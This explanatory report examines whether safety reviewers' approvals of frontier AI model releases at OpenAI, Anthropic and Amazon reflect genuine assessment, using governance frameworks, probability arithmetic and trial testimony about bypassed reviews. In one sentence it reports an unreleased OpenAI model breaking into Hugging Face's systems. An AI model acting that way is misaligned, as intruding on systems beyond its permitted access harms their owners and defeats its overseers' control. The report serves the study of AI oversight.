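# Whether Safety Reviewers' Sign-offs on AI Model Releases Reflect Genuine Assessment

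## Who approves a model release, and what an approval claims

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon build large AI models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Before releasing a new model, they test whether it could help somebody do great harm, for instance by guiding a novice through making a biological weapon or by breaking into computer networks without human help. The test scores alone don't determine whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so someone has to read them, make that judgment, and agree to the release.

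A sign-off is a recorded agreement from a person or body whose approval the company requires, or formally seeks, before it releases a model or puts it to wide use among its own staff. A safety reviewer is anyone who assesses the risks for that decision, whether an employee, a committee member or an outsider. Many reviewers work for the company that wants to launch the model, so a sign-off may reflect what they concluded from the evidence, or little more than deadline pressure and a wish to be helpful. To tell which, one first has to know who signs, who chose them, and what happens if they refuse.

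Companies set these rules in safety frameworks, which are published policies on which risks they test for and who decides. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies that had published one after the 2024 AI safety summit in Seoul. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California now requires large developers to publish one and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework. It remains unclear what would count as a violation.

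### From test results to a launch at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It sets two capability thresholds for each. A model at the "High" threshold would significantly worsen an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Such a model needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" threshold would create an unprecedented route to severe harm, and needs sufficient safeguards during development as well.

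Every model within the framework's scope first goes through automated tests, each with a warning score that OpenAI sets in advance. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report and submit it to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, conclude that it has not (a "rule-out"), or ask for a "deep dive" such as a laboratory study or an attack on the model by human experts. For a model over a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protection against each, how well that protection works, and how much risk remains. The group then recommends the launch, asks for more testing, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes others.

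The group makes recommendations, which "OpenAI Leadership" can accept or reject. The framework defines leadership as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. Leadership appoints the group's members, to renewable one-year terms, and its chair, who has the final say within the group. A chief executive who wants to launch a model has therefore chosen the people who review it. Leadership can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". Under the framework, the group should strive for recommendations that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

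The Safety and Security Committee of the board of directors sits above the chief executive. It can demand reports and review decisions, and the board may reverse them. This is the only point in the chain where someone else's refusal binds the chief executive. When the committee became an independent oversight body in September 2024, SD Times' *OpenAI announces changes to its safety and security practices* reported that it could delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns, and named Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, as its leader. But the 2025 framework does not require the committee's consent for a launch. The committee may step in, but if it does nothing the launch goes ahead, so its inaction is not a sign-off in any useful sense.

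*OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, written after the company's leadership crisis of November 2023, reports that the chief executive already appointed the advisory group for year-long terms under OpenAI's first framework. In May 2026 the company added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European law. It commits staff to recording why a model's risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation". Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework three months later, after an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

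The most recent account is OpenAI's November blog post, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model now has to pass one safety review to move from sandboxed research to employee use, and another before public release. The post mentions the same two bodies, but in looser terms. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas under the 2025 text the group receives a report on every covered model. The post may only be a summary, but if the rewritten framework keeps that "may", the group's review will be optional.

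In the same month, OpenAI also announced that it would give outsiders more access, with staff from four research organisations becoming "embedded assessors", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The company wants them to give the public a clearer view of how it evaluates and manages risk, which is a different job from approving a launch. Critics quoted in the report objected that the assessors cannot read internal messages and that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not pre-approved, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

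### Anthropic and Amazon

At Anthropic, the decisive reviewer is a single executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out the company's rules, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. A system card is the report a company publishes on a model's tests and the reasoning behind its release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it finished in spring 2026, describes how the policy works in practice. Specialists in each area of risk write up their findings, colleagues comment on them, and the papers then go to the Responsible Scaling Officer for "the ultimate determination".

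The specialists and colleagues advise the officer, who makes the final assessment. In 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, who took over from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish. Anthropic's assessor therefore has real authority, but also a founder's interest in the company. OpenAI separates the people who assess the risk from the person who accepts it, but that person can ignore their assessment.

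The officer's decision has also changed. Before February 2026, the policy required Anthropic to decide which "AI Safety Level" of protection each model needed, and much of the testing was meant to rule out the need for a higher level. Since version 3, the company has published periodic Risk Reports covering all its models. When a new model is significantly more capable than those in the latest report, the officer decides how much it changes the report's conclusions. Wide internal use can require a separate review. Before opening an early version of Mythos Preview to staff on 24 February, Anthropic held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour, the first time it had done so.

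Anthropic also has a body outside its board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under the older policy, as Stelling and colleagues describe it, the trust and the board received the reports on a model's abilities and safeguards, while the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decisions. On 29 April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. These powers let the trust increase scrutiny of an assessment and make a poor one more embarrassing, but they don't let it veto a launch.

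Amazon's reporting path is shorter. Its framework, in the passage Stelling and colleagues quote, has the evaluation team report any result above a "Critical Capability Threshold" to the senior vice-president for the model development team, the chief security officer and legal counsel. No advisory group reviews the result before it reaches these executives, and one of the three is responsible for the team that built the model. The rule would not require a report for a score just below the threshold or for a badly run test.

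### Who can challenge management

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, published their comparison in December 2025. They scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

One criterion is whether a framework provides for people who can challenge management's decisions. No company scored above 50%, and seven of the twelve scored 10% or less. OpenAI scored 50% for its Safety Advisory Group, with the reservation that leadership can decide without it. The other two companies at 50% had weaker grounds for their scores. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, has a governance board that "plausibly" challenges management. The chip maker NVIDIA interviews its engineering teams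 about risks, which falls well short of challenging an executive's decision. Anthropic scored 25% because it seeks internal and external feedback at its own discretion and has no standing body to press an objection.

The scores for the three companies described above show where the gap lies:

| What the framework provides for | OpenAI | Anthropic | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| A procedure for deciding whether to go ahead | 75% | 75% | 75% |
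| Risk reports to senior management | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| People who can challenge management | 50% | 25% | 10% or less |
| An executive risk officer | 0% | 75% | 0% |
| A board committee that oversees risk | 90% | 25% | 10% or less |

All three describe fairly well how a decision gets made, but they differ, and mostly do worse, on who could oppose it. The same pattern holds across the industry. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for their decision procedure, but the median score for an executive risk officer was zero, and scores for internal audit were also low. Stelling and colleagues think AI companies could close this gap faster than the technical ones, because they could copy the risk officers and board risk committees that banks and nuclear operators have had for decades.

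The ratings have limits, most of which the raters state. They scored what companies had written down, and a company with a thin document may have strong internal practices, or the reverse. They checked whether a commitment was present but did not judge its quality. The passages they quote from Anthropic's policy also predate version 3. A low mark on challenge therefore means that the company has not promised anyone the standing to object to launches, though people there may still object.

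### What a sign-off claims

Reviewers who sign off on a release claim less than "this model is safe". They are making a judgement about risk, and its worth depends on how they reached it. When OpenAI's advisory group recommends launching a High model, it states that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm from that deployment. The group also weighs the baseline risk from comparable models that other companies have already released. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks "remain low". It called the risk from known chemical and biological weapons very low but not negligible, and it ruled out a dramatic speeding-up of AI research with less confidence than for any earlier model.

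A review is a genuine assessment if the same reviewer, with the same employer and deadline, would have refused approval or demanded stronger safeguards had the test results shown unacceptable risk. If the reviewer would have approved the release anyway, the approval was a rubber stamp.

This definition does not depend on effort. A reviewer who would have stopped the launch over a bad score has made a genuine assessment even if it took only ten minutes to confirm that every score was far below its threshold, whereas a committee whose members already know their conclusion has not made one even after three weeks of deliberation. Many cases fall in between, because a reviewer might block a model that failed every test but approve one with a few ambiguous results. Results in this field are usually ambiguous, so how a company treats ambiguity matters. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* reports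 that the company has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had reached it. If that account is accurate, doubt alone was enough to change the safeguards a model needed, though not necessarily whether it launched.

### Four failures and an honest mistake

An approval can fall short of genuine assessment in four ways, and each leaves different traces.

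Sometimes no real review takes place. The report arrives late or runs to hundreds of pages, and the reviewer approves the model without reading the report or on a colleague's word. The reviewer may sincerely believe the model is acceptable, but that belief isn't based on the evidence.

A reviewer can also read everything, conclude that the risk is too high, and approve the release anyway. Fear for one's job, loyalty, or fatigue after repeated requests could cause this. This failure is the hardest to detect from outside, because the paperwork may be excellent and only the reviewer knows that it omits their real conclusion.

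In a third kind of failure, reviewers are careful and sincere but answer too narrow a question. In 2025 OpenAI took political persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework and left it to other policies, so a sign-off under that framework no longer covers it, however thorough the reviewers are. Anthropic concluded under its Responsible Scaling Policy that catastrophic risks from Mythos Preview were low, but kept the model from general release because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic said the policy had not required this decision. Anthropic had also considered risks outside the policy's questions, but a company that asked its reviewers only those questions could have received truthful approvals and missed this danger.

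Finally, the review may be sound, but the company may release the model anyway. In an override, an executive hears the reviewers' objection and goes ahead. OpenAI's framework openly permits this by letting leadership accept whatever risk remains. In a bypass, the company releases the model, or nearly does, without the review its own rules required. A dispute at OpenAI has centered on an allegation of this kind. The reviewers aren't at fault in either case, but the release no longer depends on their findings. An outsider who hears only that the company "has a safety review" will wrongly assume that the review influenced the release.

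An honest mistake differs from all four. The reviewer examines the evidence, asks the right question and says what they believe, and management respects the answer, but the answer is wrong because the evidence was misleading. A reviewer who approves everything, meanwhile, will be right whenever the model happens to be safe. Whether a release causes harm therefore doesn't prove whether the reviewer genuinely assessed it.

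AI tests can produce misleading evidence. OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users keep finding better ways to draw out its abilities. Anthropic disclosed that late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview it found oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model, and that it could not be confident it had found them all. If nobody had noticed these oversights, a conscientious officer could have approved the release in good faith based on wrong numbers. That approval would still have been a genuine assessment, provided that the right numbers would have changed the officer's decision.

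## What an approval can tell an outsider

Outsiders usually learn only that the company released the model and that its system card reports the responsible people agreed. How much this should reassure them depends on how likely those people would have been to approve a dangerous model. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, quantifies this. The true error rates of AI companies' reviewers are unknown, so every figure below for an AI model or its reviewers is illustrative.

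### One approval from three reviewers

Suppose development teams put forward 1,000 candidate models, of which 100 carry unacceptable risk. A careful but fallible reviewer approves 95% of the acceptable models and 20% of the unacceptable ones. The approved models then include 855 acceptable ones and 20 unacceptable ones, and the chance that an approved model is unacceptable is

(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 2.3%.

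Before the review, an outsider had reason to put that chance at 10%, so the approval removed more than three quarters of it.

Now suppose the launch date is close, the reviewer has already caused one delay, and they approve 99% of acceptable models and 80% of unacceptable ones. The chance that an approved model is unacceptable rises to 8.2%. A reviewer who rubber-stamps every model leaves that chance at 10%, the same as before the review.

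| Reviewer | Acceptable models approved (of 900) | Unacceptable models approved (of 100) | Chance that an approved model is unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 855 | 20 | 2.3% |
| Under pressure | 891 | 80 | 8.2% |
| Rubber stamp | 900 | 100 | 10% |

How much an approval tells an outsider depends only on how many times more likely the reviewer is to approve an acceptable model than an unacceptable one. The careful reviewer is almost five times as likely, and the pressured reviewer only 1.2 times as likely. An outsider sees the same word, "approved", in either case. If they think the two reviewers are equally likely to have signed, they should put the chance that the model is unacceptable at about 5%.

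When the careful reviewer refuses a model, the model is unacceptable 64% of the time. The figure is 69% for the pressured reviewer, because someone who approves nearly everything objects mainly when the case is bad. Pressure therefore removes most of an approval's value as evidence without making an objection less informative.

Even a modest chance of a false report greatly weakens strong evidence. D'Agostini's *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to this kind of reasoning, gives the example of drawing a ball from one of two boxes. Seeing a white ball makes one box about 13 times as likely as the other. If the outsider instead hears the colour from someone who tosses a die and lies on a six, the factor drops to just under 4, and it takes two such reports to recover the lost strength.

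### Asking again after a refusal

A team whose model fails review can submit it again. Suppose a reviewer wrongly approves an unacceptable model 10% of the time. If the team submits the same model five times and each decision is independent of the others, the chance of at least one wrongful approval is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The chance is the same if five such reviewers each assess the model once, independently, and any one of them can approve the release.

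An approval that follows a refusal is also much weaker evidence that a model is acceptable than an approval given at the first request. The careful reviewer in the table refuses 45 acceptable models and 80 unacceptable ones. If the teams resubmit all 125 unchanged and the reviewer judges them afresh, about 43 of the acceptable models and 16 of the unacceptable ones get through. About 27% of the models approved at the second attempt are unacceptable, compared with 2.3% of those approved at the first. An outsider who doesn't know how often the team asked can't tell which figure applies.

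The 41% assumes that each answer comes as if from a new person who has never seen the file. Mistakes usually have common causes, such as a misleading test or a gap in the reviewer's knowledge. A reviewer who remembers the case and reasons in the same way will give the same answer every time, and then five requests carry the same 10% risk as one. Real cases fall somewhere between 10% and 41%, which makes independence the worst case. (Strictly, the risk could reach 50% if each reviewer missed exactly what the other four caught, but that would be an odd coincidence.)

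This ceiling holds only if the error rate per request stays at 10%. If repeated requests wear the reviewer down, and the rate rises by five points with each request from 10% to 30%, the chance of a wrongful approval over five requests is 68%. Experiments and field data are needed to measure how much deadlines and repetition affect real reviewers.

A second review is closest to being independent of the first when the new reviewer doesn't know that the earlier one refused the model. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose judges authorise secret surveillance, has a simple guard against such gaps in knowledge. Reggie Walton (2013), then its presiding judge, explained in letters to the Senate Judiciary Committee that the court keeps its attorney's written analysis and the judge's notes on each application. When the government asks for a renewal, the next judge can read about the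 previous judge's concerns.

A team can legitimately ask for a second review when the model or the evidence has changed. The team may have added a safeguard, run the test that the reviewer found missing, or discovered that a result in the first report was wrong. An outsider can then give an approval its ordinary weight. But the change has to address the reviewer's objection, so a new filter against questions about pathogens is no reason to reconsider a refusal over cyberattacks.

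A second look at unchanged evidence can also be worthwhile, since the careful reviewer wrongly refused 45 acceptable models. But a company that wants to correct mistakes should reopen some approvals too. If it goes back only to reviewers whose answers would have blocked the release (one-sided follow-up), its corrections can only add approvals.

### When every reviewer agrees

Requiring all five reviewers to approve reverses the arithmetic, making independent errors the best case. If each reviewer wrongly approves 10% of unacceptable models and their errors are independent, all five will approve one unacceptable model in 100,000. If their errors all have the same cause, they will approve one in ten. A company that counts the signatures as separate evidence is assuming the errors are independent.

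*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows how badly this assumption can fail. Its main example is a police line-up in which each witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. It adds a 1% chance that the police ran the line-up badly, in which case each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. Starting from even odds of guilt, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability of guilt to 95%. After the first few, each further witness who agrees lowers it, because a bad line-up becomes the better explanation for so much agreement. Even if the chance of a bad line-up is only one in 10,000, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

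Gunn and colleagues cite a rule from ancient Jewish law with the same logic. The Sanhedrin, a court of 23 judges in ordinary capital cases, acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict.

The same effect applies to a release committee. If five careful reviewers with the rates in the table all approve a model, and their errors are independent, the chance that the model is unacceptable is about 1 in 22,000. That rises to about 1 in 140 if there is a 5% chance that something has made all of them ready to approve anything, such as a launch date that the chief executive has already announced. With 20 unanimous reviewers and the same 5% chance, it is about 1 in 70, so the larger committee gives less reassurance. A dissenting vote would have shown that at least one reviewer was free to dissent.

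### A record without refusals

Reviewers who have approved 20 models in a row may still be willing to refuse one. If each model has a 10% chance of being unacceptable, a perfect reviewer, who blocks every unacceptable model and no others, has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of approving all 20, because none may be unacceptable. The pressured reviewer has a 56% chance of approving all 20, and a rubber stamp always would.

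The run is some evidence of a rubber stamp, which is about eight times as likely as a perfect reviewer to produce it. That factor depends on the guess that 10% of candidates are unacceptable. At 2%, a perfect reviewer would approve all 20 models 67% of the time, and the record would be weak evidence for either explanation. The share will be low at a company whose teams know what the reviewers look for and fix problems before applying, and the reviewers will then have changed what the company releases without refusing anything.

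Press reports had cited the surveillance court's approval rate of more than 99%. Walton replied that the rate covers only final applications. The government normally submits a draft at least seven days before it wants a decision, and one of the court's attorneys writes an analysis of the draft's weaknesses for the judge. The government then learns which way the judge is leaning and can amend the application or drop it. Between July and September 2013, the court's inquiries or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4% of matters.

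In more recent figures, the two ways of counting give very different results. The US Department of Justice's report on 2025 gives the court's tally of 257 proposed applications: 157 granted, 82 modified, 15 denied in part and three denied in full. The court therefore changed or refused 39%. Among final applications for electronic surveillance, a slightly narrower group, it approved collection in 250 and modified the orders in only eight.

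These numbers show that the court doesn't simply sign whatever it receives, but they don't prove genuine assessment. Walton conceded that it can be a judgement call whether a change is substantial and whether the court alone caused it. The law professor Stephen Vladeck, quoted in the technology magazine CIO, called the data "practically useless" without a deeper sense of what the court was pushing back on. A reviewer might tighten the wording of every application and still approve one that ought to fail. A count of changed drafts at an AI company would need the same scrutiny, to establish whether the reviewers got stronger safeguards or a better-written report.

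### Why a reviewer might report what the boss believes

The pressured approvals in the table can arise without anyone threatening a reviewer. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, an economic model of performance pay, Prendergast (1993) derived the same behaviour from a firm's ordinary wish to reward hard work. A manager asks a worker to investigate something but has no objective measure of how well the worker did it. She has a rough idea of the answer, so she judges the work by how close the findings come to it. This is reasonable up to a point, since two people who both investigate properly will tend to agree. But if the worker has an inkling of her opinion, the report that pays best is the worker's best guess at what she already thinks.

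A simplified version shows the size of the effect. A reviewer's tests put a model's risk at 8 on a scale of 10, but a remark in a meeting suggests that the manager would put it at 5. The reviewer's reward shrinks with the square of the gap between the report and the manager's own estimate. The best report is then

(1 − k) × 8 + k × 5, where k = (R + M) / (R + M + H).

R and M are the error variances of the reviewer's and the manager's estimates of the risk, and H is the error variance of the hint, meaning how poorly the remark indicates the manager's view. If the reviewer has no idea what the manager thinks, H is enormous, k is close to zero, and the honest answer of 8 also pays the reviewer best. If the manager has stated her view outright, H is zero and the reviewer reports 5. When all three variances are equal, k is two thirds and the reviewer reports 6. If the company blocks releases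 at 7, that report allows a launch that the reviewer's own evidence would have stopped. The manager can't simply correct for this, because she doesn't know how much of her opinion the reviewer had picked up.

Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to drop incentive pay and accept less effort from its workers in order to keep them honest. Workers' desire to conform is also likely to make firms centralise decisions, presumably because a manager gains little by delegating to people who repeat her views.

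The theory fits safety review well. Nobody can observe whether a reviewer has estimated the risk of a catastrophe correctly, so a superior has to judge the estimate against their own opinion. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group depend on leadership for reappointment, and a planned launch date is a strong hint about what leadership believes. The theory also suggests having reviewers write down their conclusions before they learn their manager's view, so that they have nothing to conform to unless they can guess it.

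Other economists have disputed how general the problem is. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, showed that a well-designed contract can make the worker both exert effort and report truthfully. The trade-off is therefore avoidable, though a company still has to write such a contract. Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, objected that firms full of yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, and that the real problem is in government, which gets no such feedback from the market. His argument offers little reassurance about AI companies, even though they are private firms, because a wrongly approved model may sell very well and customers don't pay extra when a reviewer prevents a disaster.

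Reviewers can also sincerely share their superiors' optimism. In *Groupthink*, Bénabou modelled people who enjoy looking forward to a good future and can choose to ignore bad news about it. Their denial spreads when it harms others, because colleagues' recklessness worsens the prospects and makes the truth more painful to face. In a hierarchy, it can spread from leaders to subordinates. Comparing private notes with the official view would expose a yes-man, but not a team that has convinced itself the model is safe.

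### A court's test for symbolic review

European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing. A company can avoid this rule by having a human review the computer's proposals, so it has a motive to provide a reviewer even if the review has no effect. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) summarises the regulators' guidelines, which require the human involvement to be more than symbolic and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

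The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this standard on 4 April 2023 in a case brought by four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber said that software had flagged the drivers and that two members of its risk team had then made the final decision. Internal protocols required these employees to consider not only the software's output but also other facts that might confirm or rule out fraud. In 2021 a lower court had accepted this as human intervention, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, which notes that the two employees had to agree.

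Turner (2023) reports that the appeal court overturned that finding and treated the decisions against three of the drivers as solely automated. It held that Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act" (quoted in Biber 2024, *Between Humans and Machines*). Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the outcome, and there was no evidence that they had contacted the three drivers. The messages closing the drivers' accounts named no specific conduct. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which talking to a driver had settled the matter.

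The fourth driver lost his case. Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, and BDK Advokati reports that this made actual human intervention sufficiently plausible to the court. The software, risk team and protocols were the same for all four drivers, but only his case included an interview, where the reviewers could have learned something that changed their minds.

The ruling has no direct bearing on AI releases. It concerned what Uber could demonstrate, so someone on the risk team may still have studied all four files closely. But the court applied the right kind of test for judging a sign-off. It looked for a point at which human judgement could have changed the result, and gave no credit for having a procedure or for the number of people who signed. To pass the same test, an AI company would have to produce more than its safety framework and a list of approvers.

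In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator, which assisted in the case, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in some account closures, including temporary ones for suspected fraud and both temporary and permanent ones for low customer ratings. Uber denies ever having automated permanent closures, according to a press report that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces. The Dutch authority's finding is simpler than the 2023 ruling because it concerns decisions with no reviewer.

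### Signs of a genuine review

An outsider with access to a company's records can look for traces that a genuine assessment would be more likely to leave than a rubber stamp. Each trace is weak evidence, because an honest reviewer can leave a suspicious one and a careful bureaucrat can fake a good one. But several weak signs together can be stronger evidence than one impressive document. As *A defense of Columbo* points out, a small doubt about the source greatly weakens a single strong piece of evidence but barely weakens each of many weak ones. This holds only if the signs are independent, so it doesn't apply to five signs that all come from one memo by the launch team.

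| Sign | What would suggest a rubber stamp | Innocent explanation | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent against material to read | The reviewer approves three hours after receiving a 200-page report, at less than a minute a page | The reviewer had read drafts for weeks, or every result was far below its threshold | Dates of earlier drafts, and the questions the reviewer sent back |
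| Reasons that address contrary evidence | The written reasons repeat the team's summary and omit its worst test result | The reviewer dealt with that result in a meeting, or the company removed the passage from the public version for security | The internal memo, or the reviewer's own account of the worst result |
| Refusals and conditions | A long run of approvals with no refusals and no conditions | Teams fixed or withdrew weak models before applying, or few of the models were dangerous | Drafts that changed after the reviewer's comments, and whether the safeguards changed or only the wording |
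| Views recorded before discussion | No reviewer wrote anything down until the manager had spoken | The group was small and reached its view together while running the tests | Separate, dated notes for a later release, made before anyone hears the manager's opinion |
| Changes of mind and their causes | An objection became an approval after a reminder or a call, with no new test or safeguard | The conversation cleared up a real misunderstanding about the data | A record of what the reviewer learned between the two answers, and whether the company also went back to those who had approved |

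## Testimony and insider accounts from AI companies

Outsiders rarely see the drafts, memos and reviewers' questions that would show whether a review was genuine. Most of what the public knows about reviews at AI companies comes from employees and directors who described them afterwards, a few in court and many more anonymously to reporters. Unlike unnamed sources, witnesses under oath can be prosecuted for lying and must answer questions from the other side's lawyers. Readers also can't judge how close an unnamed source was to the decision. Documents written at the time don't depend on later memory, but even an authentic memo can be wrong.

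Most of the sworn evidence comes from a lawsuit against OpenAI. Elon Musk, who helped found the company and later started a competitor, xAI, sued it in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable purpose. Former directors and executives testified at the trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. Two witnesses described models that had skipped or nearly skipped a required safety review.

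### Three GPT-4 features and one approval

Before OpenAI created its Safety Advisory Group, it reviewed new models jointly with Microsoft, a major investor, through the Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft said in a 2023 description of its safety practices that the safety board's procedures dated to 2021. The companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a review before its first release or "downstream deployment". The safety board was separate from OpenAI's board of directors, which oversaw the chief executive, Sam Altman.

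In December 2022, a few months before GPT-4 became public, Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the model, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. Helen Toner, one of the directors, reportedly asked for the documents and learned that the safety board had approved only one.

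If this is accurate, the directors nearly relied on two sign-offs that did not exist. It isn't clear whether the safety board had refused the other two features or hadn't yet reviewed them. A refusal would mean that Altman had hidden an objection, but if the review was still pending, he might only have spoken too soon. Hagey based the story on insiders' accounts, so the public hasn't seen the paperwork itself. Still, the claim is unusually easy to check by looking for a dated approval of each feature.

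### GPT-4 in India

In 2022, Microsoft tested an early GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without the safety board's approval. The New Yorker investigated the episode in April 2026, drawing on more than 100 interviews and internal documents. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises the investigation. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, but Microsoft went ahead. OpenAI director Tasha McCauley heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman hadn't mentioned it. The researcher Jacob Hilton said the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

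Microsoft changed its public account of whether it had tested GPT-4 in India. In February 2023 it told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature there in late 2020, "based on earlier models". A spokesman, Frank Shaw, later told The New York Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4. Madhyamam reports that Microsoft then confirmed it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. This admission is the best evidence that the test took place, because a company seldom contradicts its own spokesman to admit something embarrassing unless it is true.

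The earlier statement to Semafor may have been accurate but incomplete, since a test that starts on old models can move to a new one. Similarly, Microsoft's 2023 description lists GPT-4 among the models that went through the joint review. That may well be true, but a reader of that document would not learn that some people were using the model before the review. An outsider who hears that a company reviewed a model therefore needs to know both when the review happened and when the model was first used.

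Rosie Campbell joined OpenAI in 2021, worked on its "AGI readiness" team, which prepared for AI that matches human abilities generally, and left in 2024 after the company disbanded the team. She confirmed under oath that Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 in India before the safety board had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She said the model did not present a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

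Microsoft's test bypassed the safety board, but the witness who described this under oath thought little was at stake. The board might well have approved the test if Microsoft had waited.

The complaint against Altman is narrower, because Microsoft ran the test and he is accused only of not disclosing it. Whether he concealed it depends on what he knew when he briefed the directors. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI had advised against the test, but also that OpenAI's leadership did not learn of the deployment at the time. Both can be true if junior staff gave the advice, or if "leadership" means the directors, but Altman may not have known that Microsoft had gone ahead.

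The directors counted the Indian test among their reasons for briefly firing Altman in November 2023, TechCrunch reports. He had also failed to tell them about the decision to launch ChatGPT to the public. McCauley testified that the directors' job was to oversee the business, and that they did not trust the information they received enough to make informed decisions. Toner, in video testimony, described "a pattern of behavior" with no single cause, including resistance to the board's oversight. Directors who can't trust the information they receive can't act as a check on releases, even if they are willing to refuse one.

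### Mira Murati's deposition

On 6 May 2026 the court watched a video deposition in which Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, described a conversation with Altman about a new GPT model. She said Altman had told her that the legal department had determined the model did not need to go through the safety board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she said no.

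Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as general counsel and is now its chief strategy officer. She testified that what Kwon told her and what Altman told her "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the safety board.

Murati heard from both Altman and Kwon, so she can testify directly that their accounts differed. That Altman knew his was wrong is an inference. He could have misunderstood a lawyer's advice or heard something different from someone else in the legal department. Murati called the difference a "misalignment", which would fit a misunderstanding, although she was blunter when asked about his truthfulness. Sworn testimony from Kwon, or the legal advice in writing, would do more to settle the matter than further testimony about Altman's character.

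By Murati's account, she doubted what chief executive Altman had told her, asked Kwon, who would know, and sent the model to review, so the bypass never happened. The safeguard depended on her suspicion. An executive who trusted Altman, or who was grateful for a faster launch, would have had no reason to call Kwon.

### Altman's answers and the verdict

Altman testified on 12 May. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, report that he disagreed with the testimony depicting him as dishonest. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* describes how Musk's lawyers used statements by Murati, Toner and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, to attack his credibility in cross-examination. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* reports that when the lawyers asked about former colleagues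 who had accused him of telling different people opposite things, he repeatedly said he had not seen their testimony. Asked whether business associates had called him deceptive and a liar, he replied, "I have heard people say that."

These answers concern his general reputation, not which lawyer he had spoken to about the model or what that lawyer had told him. Neither side had much reason to dwell on the point, because the lawsuit was about the fate of a charity.

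OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to concede that the company probably needed significant funding to reach its goal, and that in her "speculative opinion" its approach to safety was better than xAI's. Both points help OpenAI against Musk, who was suing a rival, but neither contradicts her account of the Indian test. Musk's side also called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, as a paid expert. He did not witness the events and was giving an opinion about good practice when he told the court that if a model needs a safety review, "it needs to happen".

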